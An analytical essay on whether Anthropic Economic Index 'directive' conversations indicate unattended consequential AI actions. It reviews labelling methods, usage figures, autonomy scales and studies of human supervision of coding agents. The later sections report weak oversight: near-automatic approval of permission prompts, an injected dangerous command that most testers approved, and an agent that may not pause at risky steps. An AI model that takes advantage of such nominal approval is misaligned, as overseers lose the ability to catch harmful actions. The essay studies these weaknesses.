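# Whether a directive conversation with an AI system counts as unattended consequential action

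## What the directive label records and what it is asked to show

In a directive conversation, a person hands a complete task to an AI system, and little or no interaction follows the system's answer. The term comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Each edition sorts a large sample of conversations by how the user works with the model. The share labeled directive rose from 27% to 39% between December 2024 and August 2025. Whether this rise shows that AI systems act on their own more often, and so are more likely to do harm with nobody watching, depends on how conversations are labeled and on what a system would have to do, beyond answering, to cause such harm.

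### A distinction drawn to study jobs

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues set up the index to learn how AI is affecting work. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (2025) maps conversations to O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations as lists of tasks, nearly 20,000 in all. The approach follows labour economists, who often treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask whether a worker or a machine does each one. Technology can automate a task, substituting for human labour, or augment it, complementing human labour by helping a person do the task. The paper takes this distinction from the economist David Autor, who argued in 2015 that technologies that automate some tasks often raise the demand for people in others.

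The distinction between automation and augmentation matters for pay and employment. A translator may lose a commission if a publisher has Claude translate a leaflet, but may have time for more commissions if the translator has Claude check a draft. To an economist, it doesn't matter whether the publisher reads the leaflet before printing it or a program posts it straight to a website, because the translator has lost the work either way. But anyone worried about a harmful error in the leaflet needs to know whether someone reads it first, and the distinction doesn't capture that.

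Anthropic has kept using the pair for its original purpose. Its later measure of how exposed each occupation is to AI scores a job higher if people use AI for the job's tasks in relatively automated ways. The first discussion of the rising directive share, by Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, was also about jobs. They asked whether the rise came from better models or from users learning to delegate. They reasoned that better models might displace the workers who now do the tasks, while a rise due to learning would favour workers who adapt quickly. Neither explanation concerns accidents. Press coverage has also kept to jobs. Axios, in *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), explained automation with the example request "translate this into French".

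### How a conversation gets its label

Handa and colleagues defined five patterns of collaboration and sorted them into the economists' two groups. The examples below are theirs, some shortened.

| Pattern | What the user does | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a complete task with minimal interaction | "Format this technical documentation in Markdown" | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Goes through several rounds, mainly reporting what happened on trying the answer | Pastes a Python script that gives an error, then comes back with the next error | Automation |
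| Task iteration | Goes through several rounds, refining what the AI produced | Asks for a draft marketing strategy, then for concrete metrics in it | Augmentation |
| Learning | Seeks an explanation, and no finished piece of work | "Can you explain how neural networks work?" | Augmentation |
| Validation | Has the AI check the user's own work | Asks whether the logic of a database query is correct | Augmentation |

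The automation share is the sum of the directive and feedback loop shares. The other three patterns make up the augmentation share.

Counting both directive and feedback loop conversations as automation suits the study of jobs but is a poor fit for questions about oversight. The vast majority of feedback loop conversations in the first sample concerned coding and debugging, with the user repeatedly passing error messages back to the model. These tasks count as automated because the user adds little skill. But the user typically also ran the code, saw it fail and decided to continue, so a person carried out every action outside the chat window. Directive conversations were mostly writing and other content generation, and many involved business emails or geometry problems.

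The boundaries between the patterns are not entirely firm. Anthropic's June 2026 edition illustrates the feedback loop with a request to edit an email and then make it more casual, which the 2025 wording seems to place under task iteration.

Handa and colleagues based their first set of figures on one million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, dating from 16 to 23 December 2024. The sample covered users of the free and Pro versions but not business customers. A tool named Clio sorted the conversations by giving each transcript to a Claude model with a fixed set of instructions. To protect users' privacy, it gave the researchers only aggregated results.

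Handa and colleagues published those instructions in full. The model receives one transcript and has to identify its primary collaboration pattern, with attention to "how the human structures their requests and engages with the AI assistant". The instructions then list the five patterns, each with a one-line definition. If a conversation shows several patterns, the model must choose the most frequent. If it is unsure, or the transcript gives too little context, it must answer "None", and it is encouraged to use that answer liberally. It writes two or three sentences of reasoning before giving its label. The published shares come from adding up these labels.

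Almost everything in this procedure concerns the user's side of the exchange. The wording doesn't specify how few messages count as minimal interaction, so the model has to judge that from the transcript. Because each conversation gets a single label, a long session in which the user mostly hands over tasks but occasionally asks for an explanation is labeled directive as a whole. The published prompt doesn't ask what tools the model could use, whether anything changed outside the conversation, or whether a person looked at the result later. One user might ask for a birthday poem and leave with it, while another tells an AI system with access to a company's database to delete the old customer records and then goes to lunch. Both users have structured their requests in the same way, so a model that follows the instructions faithfully will label both conversations directive.

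Handa and colleagues checked the labels against human judgement. They examined 150 conversations by hand and found that the model had chosen the best available category in 136 of them, or 90.7%. For a sample of that size, the usual calculation gives a range of roughly 85% to 94%. The conversations came from users who had sent Anthropic feedback, and the researchers acknowledged that these probably differ from ordinary use. The result is still respectable for a one-line definition applied to a messy transcript. But the raters judged whether "directive" was the right word for the way a person had worked with Claude, so even a perfect score would not show whether anything happened outside the chat window, let alone whether it was dangerous.

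The same researchers noted that users might edit and adjust an answer outside the chat window, in which case the true proportion of augmentation would be higher than the measured one. They also could not observe whether a user copied a piece of code into a program, checked a claim against another source, or took a paragraph as inspiration and wrote something else. For the study of jobs, these are caveats about precision. They matter more to someone who wants to infer a lack of oversight, because the transcript doesn't record the reading, checking and rewriting that would count as oversight. An editor who has Claude draft a press release in one message and then spends an hour correcting it in a word processor adds one directive conversation to the total.

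### The published figures

The main figures for Claude.ai come from three editions of the index. Appel and colleagues give the August 2025 figures. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, January 2026) gives the November 2025 figures and restates the earlier ones. The last column covers business traffic through Anthropic's application programming interface (API), which developers use to connect their own software to Claude.

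| Sample | Augmentation, Claude.ai | Automation, Claude.ai | Directive alone, Claude.ai | Automation, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 57%, later restated as 56% | 43%, later restated as 41% | 27% | no figure |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% | about three-quarters |

The two versions of the December 2024 split differ because some conversations fit none of the five patterns. The original figures add up to 100%, so they presumably exclude those conversations, while the restated figures include them in the total.

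August 2025 was the first edition in which automation exceeded augmentation. The directive share rose by twelve points, while the feedback loop share, calculated by subtracting directive from automation, fell from about 14% to about 10%. Users were relaying fewer errors and more often asking only once. Appel and colleagues also found that the share of tasks that involved creating new code more than doubled, from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share spent on debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. One of their explanations is that models had become better at producing a good answer on the first attempt, so users needed fewer corrections. If that is right, much of the rise in the directive share may come from conversations that would have taken four rounds in 2024 and took one in 2025. In these cases, the user asks for the same function and pastes it into the same program, but the label changes from task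 iteration or feedback loop to directive.

They also suggested that users may have grown more confident about handing over whole tasks, and that the user base may have changed. There is some later evidence that changes in the user base matter. *Learning curves*, a March 2026 report (Anthropic, 2026), found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than other users to work in the directive way. A wave of new sign-ups could therefore raise the directive share even if no individual changed their habits.

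The model that assigns the labels has also changed. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the August 2025 data, and Sonnet 3.7 labelled the data for the preceding edition. To measure the effect, Appel and colleagues relabelled the August data with the older model, which put automation at 45%, against 49% from the newer one. Automation had still risen since the earlier editions, across a wide range of occupations, but the change of model alone had moved the total by four points. For November 2025 Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5, and the automation share was four points lower than in August. The fall may still be real, since the directive share dropped by seven points and Anthropic describes the effect of changing models as usually modest. But movements of a few points between editions deserve little weight.

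Anthropic tentatively attributed the November fall to product changes in the intervening months, including file creation and memory that persists between conversations, which may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It also held that the underlying trend is still towards automation, since the November share remained above the level of late 2024. The directive share fell in a period when the product could do more, which is striking if that share is taken as a gauge of what AI systems do on their own.

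The figures for business traffic look more alarming, with 64% of API records in November 2025 labelled directive, twice the proportion on Claude.ai. Some of the gap reflects real differences in use, since companies build Claude into programs that classify documents or draft replies by the thousand. Some of it arises because API requests arrive with nothing to link them to earlier exchanges, so Anthropic could analyse each record only as a single prompt and response, in some cases cut from the middle of a longer session. Such a record can hardly show a user refining an answer over several rounds. If a customer service clerk spends twenty minutes reworking a letter with Claude through the company's own software, the sample may hold only one exchange, which looks like a task handed over and finished.

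The unit became even harder to interpret from early 2026. The API sample covers traffic that goes directly to Anthropic, and a footnote in Anthropic's March report explains that this includes Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By then Claude Code had grown to a large share of the sampled traffic. It splits a programming job into many smaller API calls, which the labelling treats as distinct tasks, so one afternoon's work on a program can enter the figures as dozens of records. In the same report, the automation share of API traffic fell sharply, though API workflows were still directive far more often than conversations on Claude.ai.

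The published series becomes sparser after November 2025. Anthropic reported a slight increase in the augmentation share on Claude.ai for 5 to 12 February 2026, which came from small rises in the validation and learning patterns. The June 2026 edition uses data from the spring, sampled continuously instead of in single weeks. It compares groups of survey respondents by automation share, but its main text gives no overall automation or directive share to compare with the earlier ones. In July, Anthropic (2026) launched a tool that lets people ask Claude about the existing index data, but this was not a new edition. In mid-November, the index's home page still listed 26 June 2026 as the date of its last update.

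### Why a rise in the share can look like a rise in risk

A careful reader can reasonably take these figures as a warning. Handa and colleagues described automated use as cases in which "AI directly executes tasks with minimal human involvement". When Appel and colleagues announced the increase from 27% to 39%, they said users were entrusting Claude with more autonomy. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that API workflows are more directive, "with less need for a human in the loop", and "human in the loop" is a standard phrase for the person who can stop a machine from making a mistake. Together with the rising figures, these descriptions seem to imply that AI is carrying out more tasks with fewer people involved, so more can go wrong unseen.

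According to Anthropic, most use of Claude was conversational a year before the June 2026 edition, but by that summer sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks that Claude carried out through Claude Code and Cowork, sometimes working autonomously for hours. The company concluded that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. It is reasonable to suppose that people who get used to handing whole tasks to a chatbot will later hand them to a system that can do more than talk. The directive share might therefore be an early indicator of something dangerous, even if few directive conversations are dangerous themselves.

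The difficulty is that "minimal interaction" describes how much a user and a model say to each other, while the worry is whether anyone was in a position to prevent an effect in the world. Someone may spend an hour checking the result of a short exchange, while a long, collaborative one can produce a string of changes that nobody examines. Anthropic distinguishes the label from autonomy, in the sense of decisions left to the model, and has since scored autonomy separately on a scale from 1 to 5.

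Delegation means handing a task to the AI, whatever happens to the result afterwards, so every directive conversation involves delegation. A tool call is a single request by a model to use outside software, for instance to run code, send a message or change a file. An agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions. An action is a change that the AI system makes outside the conversation through a tool call. Producing text that a person may or may not use does not count as an action. Many agents ask the user to confirm an action before it goes ahead, but under a setting called auto-approve they act without the user confirming each action.

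Suppose the owner of a small shop pastes a customer's angry letter into an AI system and writes, "Deal with this complaint." In an ordinary chat window, the system drafts a polite reply, and the owner removes a sentence that promises too much before sending it from her own email account. In a second version, the system has access to that account and to the shop's payment software. It drafts the reply, proposes a refund, and waits for her to approve them. In a third, she has switched on auto-approve, so the system sends the reply and pays the refund while she is serving someone else, and she learns of both that evening. All three are directive conversations under the 2025 definition, because the user writes one short instruction and gets back a complete task. But her exposure to a bad decision by the system is very different in each, because of what the software is permitted to do and when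 she sees its decisions, and the labelling prompt doesn't cover either of these.

To count as the kind of event that the worry is about, a use of AI has to pass three tests.

One thing the directive label is asked to show is whether the system acted at all. In the chat window, the system produced text and the owner sent it. A directive conversation that ends in text may still lead to harm if the text is wrong and someone relies on it, but a person has to decide to rely on it before the harm occurs.

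Another question is whether anyone could have stopped the action. An action is unattended if no person approved it beforehand and no person was in a position to stop it before it took effect. The owner could have stopped the action when she had to click the button, but not with auto-approve. Even the click may be a weak check if it is hurried. A related question is whether people who read the AI's response in a chat window and apply it have reviewed it. Those who use the directive share to measure risk tend to assume that they have or haven't, without saying so.

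The remaining test is whether the action is consequential, meaning that its failure would cause someone real loss, especially if nobody could reasonably undo the effect. The shop owner cannot recall the email, but she may be able to recover a mistaken refund with a phone call. If the system had only saved its draft in a folder, that would also have been an action, and possibly an unattended one, but hardly a consequential one.

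A use of AI counts as an unattended consequential action only if it passes all three tests, and the presence or absence of the directive label doesn't show whether it passes any of them. If the owner had spent the afternoon discussing the complaint with the system, asking for a warmer tone and then a shorter version, the conversation would have counted as task iteration, and so as augmentation, even if auto-approve had been on and the refund had already been paid.

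## Did the AI system act, or did it only answer?

The shop's refund goes out only if the software around the model can issue it. Whether an AI system acted therefore depends on who or what performs the last step of the task. Engineers developed a way to determine this long before chatbots existed.

### Four stages of a task

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), proposed a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level the machine gives no help. Around the middle it suggests a course of action and carries it out if the operator approves, and at the highest it decides everything and ignores the operator. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own AI agents by risk, traces today's autonomy levels back to that scale.

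A single scale, though, can't show that a machine does nearly all of one part of a job and none of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. Information acquisition is gathering data. Information analysis is working out what the data imply, including what is likely to happen next. Decision selection is choosing between possible courses of action. Action implementation is carrying out the choice, with the machine replacing the person's hand or voice. A photocopier that sorts and staples pages automates more of this function than one that leaves the sorting to the user.

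Their main example was air traffic control. A computer may track every aircraft, predict that two of them will pass too close and recommend a turn, but the controller still has to tell the pilot to make it. The computer then does most of the work of gathering information, analysing it and choosing an action, but it does not carry the action out.

In many directive chats, the AI system does the research but leaves the action to the user. Suppose a user writes, "Find me the cheapest flight that gets to Lisbon before noon on Friday." The system searches the web, compares fares and arrival times, and names one flight. The user wrote only one sentence, but she still has to buy the ticket, and she may decide to take the train instead. If the system had been given access to her payment card and had booked the seat, it would have automated the purchase as well.

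The four-function model is difficult to apply to language models. If the task is to write a birthday poem, writing the poem completes the task, so one could argue that the system has automated all four functions. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), a paper on the use of language models in social science, similarly treats producing text as acting. It borrows the military strategist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and places a plain chat model in the acting phase alone because the model turns a prompt into text. That convention is reasonable for comparing types of software, but it is of little use for judging risk because it counts every answer as an act. To look for a change outside the conversation, it helps to describe a task by the effect somebody wants, such as a seat on a flight or a message in a customer's inbox, and then ask how that effect comes about.

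### One request in four settings

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that her discount code fails at checkout and asks what to do. Someone at the shop passes her message to an AI system with the instruction "Reply to this customer."

In an ordinary chat window, the employee pastes in the message and gets back a reply that apologizes and suggests trying the code in capital letters. The employee gathered the information, and the model worked out a likely cause and chose the wording. With access to the shop's order records, the model could have gathered some of the information too. Looking up a record takes a tool call, but it changes nothing outside the conversation, so it is not an action. Either way, the customer hears nothing until the employee sends something. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* illustrates the same limit with the expenses from a business trip, where Claude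 without tools can read a receipt but cannot file it.

If the chat has access to the shop's mailbox and permission to send, the same instruction may produce the same reply word for word, but the system now sends it, and that is an action. One setting may make the whole difference. In its chat apps, Anthropic lets users choose, for each kind of action, whether Claude may always do it, needs approval, or may not do it at all. A user might let it read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. If the shop blocks sending, the chat can only return text. If the shop requires approval and the employee gives it, the system has still acted, because it sent the reply, no matter how effective the approval was as a check.

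A coding agent such as Claude Code works directly on the files on a developer's computer. The developer who maintains the shop's website types the same four words into one. The agent reads the checkout code, finds that it rejects lower-case letters, edits the file, runs the tests and prints a suggested reply. It has acted, because it changed the file, even though the customer has received nothing. Someone who checked only whether the reply was sent would conclude that the system had only answered. For such agents, the test has to cover every change made along the way, including changes the user never mentioned.

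The shop could also use its own program instead of an employee. The program would collect each incoming message, pass it to a model through the API with a fixed instruction, and email the customer whatever text came back. It makes more sense to treat the model and the program as one system, with the sending step as a tool call that the shop wrote in advance, than to consider the model alone. On that reading, the system acts every time a customer writes. A strict reading of the definition of an action would exclude this case, since the model makes no tool call and only produces text. But the definition contrasts actions with text that a person may or may not use, and here no person has that choice. If the program instead puts each text in a queue for a clerk, the system has produced a draft.

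| Setting | Gathering | Analysing and choosing | Carrying out | Did the system act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat that returns text | Employee, or the model if it can look up records | Model | Employee sends the reply | No |
| Chat that can send email | Model | Model | Model sends the reply | Yes |
| Coding agent | Model | Model | Model edits the code; the reply stays on the screen | Yes, but not on the customer |
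| Company's program, no clerk | Program | Model | Program sends the reply | Yes, if model and program count as one system |

A model labelling the four exchanges could reasonably call all of them directive. A record in the API sample looks the same whether the text then goes to a customer or to a clerk. In the January 2026 edition of the index, Appel and colleagues report that one group of requests in business traffic, "Analyze emails and draft replies for business correspondence", made up 0.28% of the sample, or about 2,800 of a million transcripts. That label describes the request, not what each company's software did with the response, so the word "draft" doesn't establish that somebody checked the reply.

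*Beyond Static Responses* describes how systems at several levels of capability handle a similar email task. The simplest classifies or summarises single messages on demand. A more capable one remembers the user's preferences and drafts replies. The most capable monitors incoming mail, resolves calendar conflicts and starts follow-ups. It makes these changes all day without a user request, so there is very little evidence for a label based on how users phrase their requests.

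### What conversations produce

In June 2026 Anthropic added a classifier that identifies the main output of each conversation. Anthropic calls this output an artifact, whether it is text in the chat window or a separate file. Across chat and Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work, 93% of conversations produced an artifact. The most common were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%), and guidance (11%). The artifact was a conversational output, such as an explanation, in about a third of conversations, a written deliverable in another third, and code or technical work in about a sixth.

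These figures describe the output of the model's analysis and choices. An explanation of how mortgages work leaves nothing further for a machine to carry out, though the reader may act on it later. A report has later steps, such as filing it or sending it to a client, but the classifier records only the report. Among conversations about work, 7% produced email drafts, the closest match to the shop's request. That share doesn't show how many of the emails reached anyone, or whether a person or the system sent them.

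The 7% of conversations without an artifact are not necessarily harmless either. If someone asks a desktop agent to clear out a folder, the main result is that files are gone, and a classifier that checks for a finished product might not detect one. The 93% also combines chat, which mainly returns text, with Cowork, which is meant to work on the user's files. In a summary of its January edition, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it is not always clear how conversations on Claude.ai correspond to changes in the real world.

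A count of sessions that used a tool to change something would answer the question more directly, but the categories in Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) don't provide one. *How people are using Claude Cowork* covers 1.2 million sessions from 11 to 31 May 2026, all on a product that can act. An automated system sorted them into 20 categories of work, the largest being business processes and operations (33.4%) and content creation and copywriting (16.4%). Customer support accounted for only 0.8%. Each category can include both sessions in which the system acted and sessions in which it only answered. For example, building an onboarding checklist counts as business operations whether the agent leaves the checklist in a folder or sends it to forty new employees.

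The evidence is firmer for coding agents, because the software itself logs changes to files. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to assign each of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, from October 2025 to April 2026, to one kind of work. Writing, fixing, testing and orchestrating code made up 56% of sessions, and operating software, which includes deploying it and changing its configuration, made up 17%. In more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code, the automatic logs showed lines added or deleted. The share of sessions spent operating software grew from 14% to 21% over the period.

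In much of Claude Code use, then, the system clearly acts. Most of these actions may be minor. Editing a line of code on a developer's laptop changes something outside the conversation, but the developer may soon discard the edit, and the researchers could not observe whether people used the code. They also excluded non-interactive sessions, in which no person takes part, though they described these as a substantial share of activity.

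In the same study, each user prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. This count is broader than the strict meaning of "action" because it includes reading files as well as editing them. With about four prompts in a typical session, a developer might set off about forty actions, an unknown number of which change anything.

### Judgement left to the model

Anthropic's autonomy score measures how far a user left decisions to the AI, not whether the AI acted. Claude reads a transcript and rates it from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). In January 2026, Appel and colleagues used the request "Translate this paragraph into French" to distinguish the score from the automation label. The request is highly automated because the user hands the task over, but low in autonomy because the original text settles most of what the translation should contain. They checked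 the new scores against a researcher's ratings on a small set of transcripts and claimed only that the scores were right in their general direction.

The score concerns what Parasuraman and colleagues call decision selection, and a system can have wide freedom to choose without being able to carry out anything. The June edition found the lowest autonomy in calculations, translations and short question-and-answer exchanges, and the highest in apps, websites, games and presentations. A user who asks for a game about penguins leaves the rules and the design to the model, but the result is only a game. The instruction "delete every customer record older than 2020" leaves the model almost nothing to decide, but it is much more dangerous if the system is connected to the database.

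Business traffic shows the same pattern. Although API use is more directive, Appel and colleagues found that Claude.ai users gave the AI more autonomy on average. Companies mostly send the model narrow, well-specified jobs. Their programs are also the most likely to act on the model's text without anyone stepping in, as with the shop's automatic replies. If that is right, someone who used the autonomy score to look for systems that act would tend to pick the wrong traffic.

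Anthropic compared the score across its products in June 2026. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and Cowork, and they scored higher for 26 of 31 types of output. About two thirds of the gap came from users delegating the same tasks more fully in Claude Code, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs. More capable models explain some of the gap, since Opus, Anthropic's larger model, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But among conversations that ran on the smaller Sonnet model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher, so the product seems to matter more than the model.

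A gap of 0.37 is about a tenth of the scale's range, which is modest for a comparison between a chat window and an agent that can edit files. But the score was never meant to measure the difference between those two kinds of system.

Blog posts show why a directive conversation may not involve a consequential action. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. The Claude Code session looks far more like delegation, and the directive label would fit it well, but the agent has probably only saved a text file on the writer's computer. Somebody still has to publish the post before readers can see it. If a writer instead spends 13 rounds refining a post in a chat connected to her website and then has the chat publish it, the model has less to decide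 but its actions have more effect.

Claude Code sessions also allow a direct comparison of who decides with how much the system does. A classifier listed the decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Execution decisions are still choices, and they belong with decision selection. Anthropic counted about 16 actions per prompt where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. The agent still took about eight actions per prompt where users made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

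The *TrustX* framework uses a five-level scale of agent autonomy that Feng and colleagues defined by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an "operator" who directs everything the agent does. An agent at this level can still change things outside the conversation with every instruction it follows.

### Tasks that could be handed over

Other figures concern what agents could do. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026), published in October, gives an index of how far AI agents could take over the tasks in people's jobs. Two Claude models rated 18,796 task statements from O*NET on a four-level scale. The ratings were based on the technology publicly available that month, meaning agents that can use tools, run code, browse the web and handle files, but have no body. When the models disagreed, the index used the lower rating.

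| Level | What an agent could do | Share of task statements |
|---|---|---|
| L0, no meaningful role | Nothing that performs or much speeds up a substantial part of the task | 25.9% |
| L1, augmentation | Assist step by step while a person does the task | 24.1% |
| L2, partial delegation | Carry out substantial parts alone, with a person doing an essential step or checking the work before use | 47.6% |
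| L3, full delegation | Finish the whole task, given only the goal and access | 2.4% |

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño weighted the tasks by employment in 146 countries and concluded that agents could take on at least part of the tasks that fill 35.2% of working time, and could fully take on tasks that fill 2.5%. They explicitly rule out reading the larger figure as the share of work that agents already do. They call the index an upper bound on delegation, and point out that a person may still do a fully delegable task because the agent costs too much, the systems it needs aren't connected, or nobody will take responsibility for the result.

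The words "given only the goal and access" matter most for whether a system acted. Every rating assumes that somebody has already supplied the access, and that access separates a chat that can send email from one that only returns text. The researchers also recorded barriers to full delegation. In the four groups of office occupations, the most frequent barrier was access, which applied to between 64% and 74% of the work, weighted by importance and frequency, because the tasks depend on systems, data or places that an agent would not normally reach.

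Full delegation does not require an action either. Among the ten most delegable occupations, coding and proof-reading clerks had the largest share of fully delegable work, at 67.7%. An agent can finish a proof-reading task by returning a corrected text, which makes the task L3 even though it may involve nothing outside the conversation. Contact centre sales staff also ranked near the top, with 43.1% of their work fully delegable. But each task statement gets one rating, so a task like answering the shop's customer would score the same in all four settings, whether the system sent the reply or left it on the screen.

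The ratings also depend on the instructions given to the model doing the rating. When the researchers gave Sonnet, their primary rater, the standard Claude Code instructions, which describe it as a coding agent with tools, the share of 1,500 sample tasks it placed at L2 or above rose from 37.6% to 56.8%, though the tasks and definitions were the same. The same change barely affected the ratings from Haiku, the second rater, but Haiku rated tasks higher to begin with, and its ratings alone would have put the headline figure at 51.4%.

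The index also ranks occupations in nearly the same order as an earlier measure of whether language models could halve the time a task takes, with a correlation of 0.93. It would therefore be poor at distinguishing occupations in which agents act from those in which chatbots only help.

As a check, a group led by one of the researchers rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers. The two sets of ratings agreed closely overall, but the human raters were more likely to call a task fully delegable. They placed 50 tasks at L3, and the models had placed 42 of those at L2. For those 42 tasks, both ratings meant that an agent could do most of the work, but they differed on whether a person would still need to check the result.

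## Could anyone have stopped the action?

Once a system has acted, the next question is whether a person could have prevented the effect. The shop owner who switched on auto-approve did not confirm the refund, but she may have been watching the screen when it went out, or she may have been asleep. Whether she could have stopped it depends on where she was, how soon she would have spotted the mistake, and how long the payment took to go through.

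### Four arrangements of supervision

Agents run under four main levels of human supervision. A person can approve each action while the agent waits, watch the agent and interrupt if something goes wrong, or check what it did after it finishes. At the fourth level, no person is involved, because a program starts the agent on a schedule or in response to an event, such as an incoming message, and the agent works in the background.

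An action is attended by definition if a person approves it. It is unattended if it happens in a background run with nobody present, or if a person reviews it only afterwards, because the effect has already happened. One run can contain both kinds of action, since a review that comes too late for one step may come before a later, more serious one. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight that hand over proposed code changes for review by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nobody supervises an edit the agent makes at 3 a.m., but if the change joins the company's main code only after an engineer accepts it, a person can still stop that step.

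*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Its scale, which *TrustX* uses, has five user roles. The last column of the table matches each role to the nearest of the four arrangements.

| User's role | Who leads the work | What the user can do | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
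| Operator | User; the agent helps on request | Control everything; the agent's own suggestions wait for approval | Approval before each action |
| Collaborator | User and agent together | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time | Watching, with the power to interrupt |
| Consultant | Agent, which asks for preferences and expertise | Pause the agent and request changes, perhaps without being able to take over | Watching, with the power to interrupt |
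| Approver | Agent, except when it is stuck or reaches a step that needs sign-off | Approve or refuse at those points | Approval for some actions only |
| Observer | Agent | Read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch | Watching, review afterwards or no person, depending on who reads the logs |

"Approver" is a slightly misleading name, because an approver sees only the actions that the agent submits, and the rest go ahead without approval. Someone who confirms every action is closer to an operator.

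Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level. A user in the operator role does the research herself while the agent suggests search terms, and a user in the observer role gets a finished report with data analysis and charts. Developers can therefore choose how much supervision an agent gets separately from how capable it is.

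The roles describe what a product allows, and people may behave differently. An approver may click "yes" without reading, while an observer may read every line of the log, ready to switch the agent off. Feng and colleagues also count an AI agent as a user if it sends a request to another agent. An agent's approver could therefore be another agent, with no person in a position to stop the action.

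### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined single tool calls by business customers and interactive sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In the Claude Code sessions, the researchers could follow the work from start to finish and see when the agent stopped and why.

Anthropic first measured the length of each turn, the stretch from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had varied only between 40 and 55 seconds over the preceding months. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggested that the decline came from a doubling of the user base,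 which brought in more varied sessions, and from people returning from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

The rise in turn length was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it. Anthropic thinks experienced users also came to trust the tool more and gave it more ambitious tasks. But turn length is a poor measure of supervision. A 45-minute turn shows that the agent kept working without a new instruction, but the user may have been reading along the whole time or been away.

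Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting.

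This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. The auto-approve figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. Claude Code also required approval by default at the time, so some of the increase may come from people finding the auto-approve setting. Both rates cover interactive sessions in general, so they don't show that the people who turned off approval were the ones who interrupted more. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their interruption rate nearly doubled, but about 91% of their turns still ran without an interruption.

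Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves. Some of the corrections must have stopped a mistake, but many interruptions had nothing to do with preventing harm, so an interruption is good evidence that someone was present but weaker evidence that they were watching for danger.

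Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches, while 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. A request for approval can give a person a chance to stop an action that the settings would have allowed. But it protects the user only if the model recognises that the action is risky, and Anthropic acknowledged that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Feng and colleagues likewise leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

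### How much an approval is worth

Figures Anthropic published in August 2026 suggest that approval before each action is a weak safeguard. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. A high rate is to be expected because most prompts concern harmless commands, but users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. That figure isn't directly comparable with February's auto-approve rates, which were broken down by users' experience.

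Anthropic also tested approval in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

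The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so developers at work might be more careful. Anthropic was also using the results to justify replacing the prompts. But the fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss because it occurred within the same environment, and it fits Anthropic's earlier observation that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. Under the definition, a dangerous command that somebody carelessly approves after fifty prompts is still attended. A count of unattended actions would therefore miss many that had only nominal supervision.

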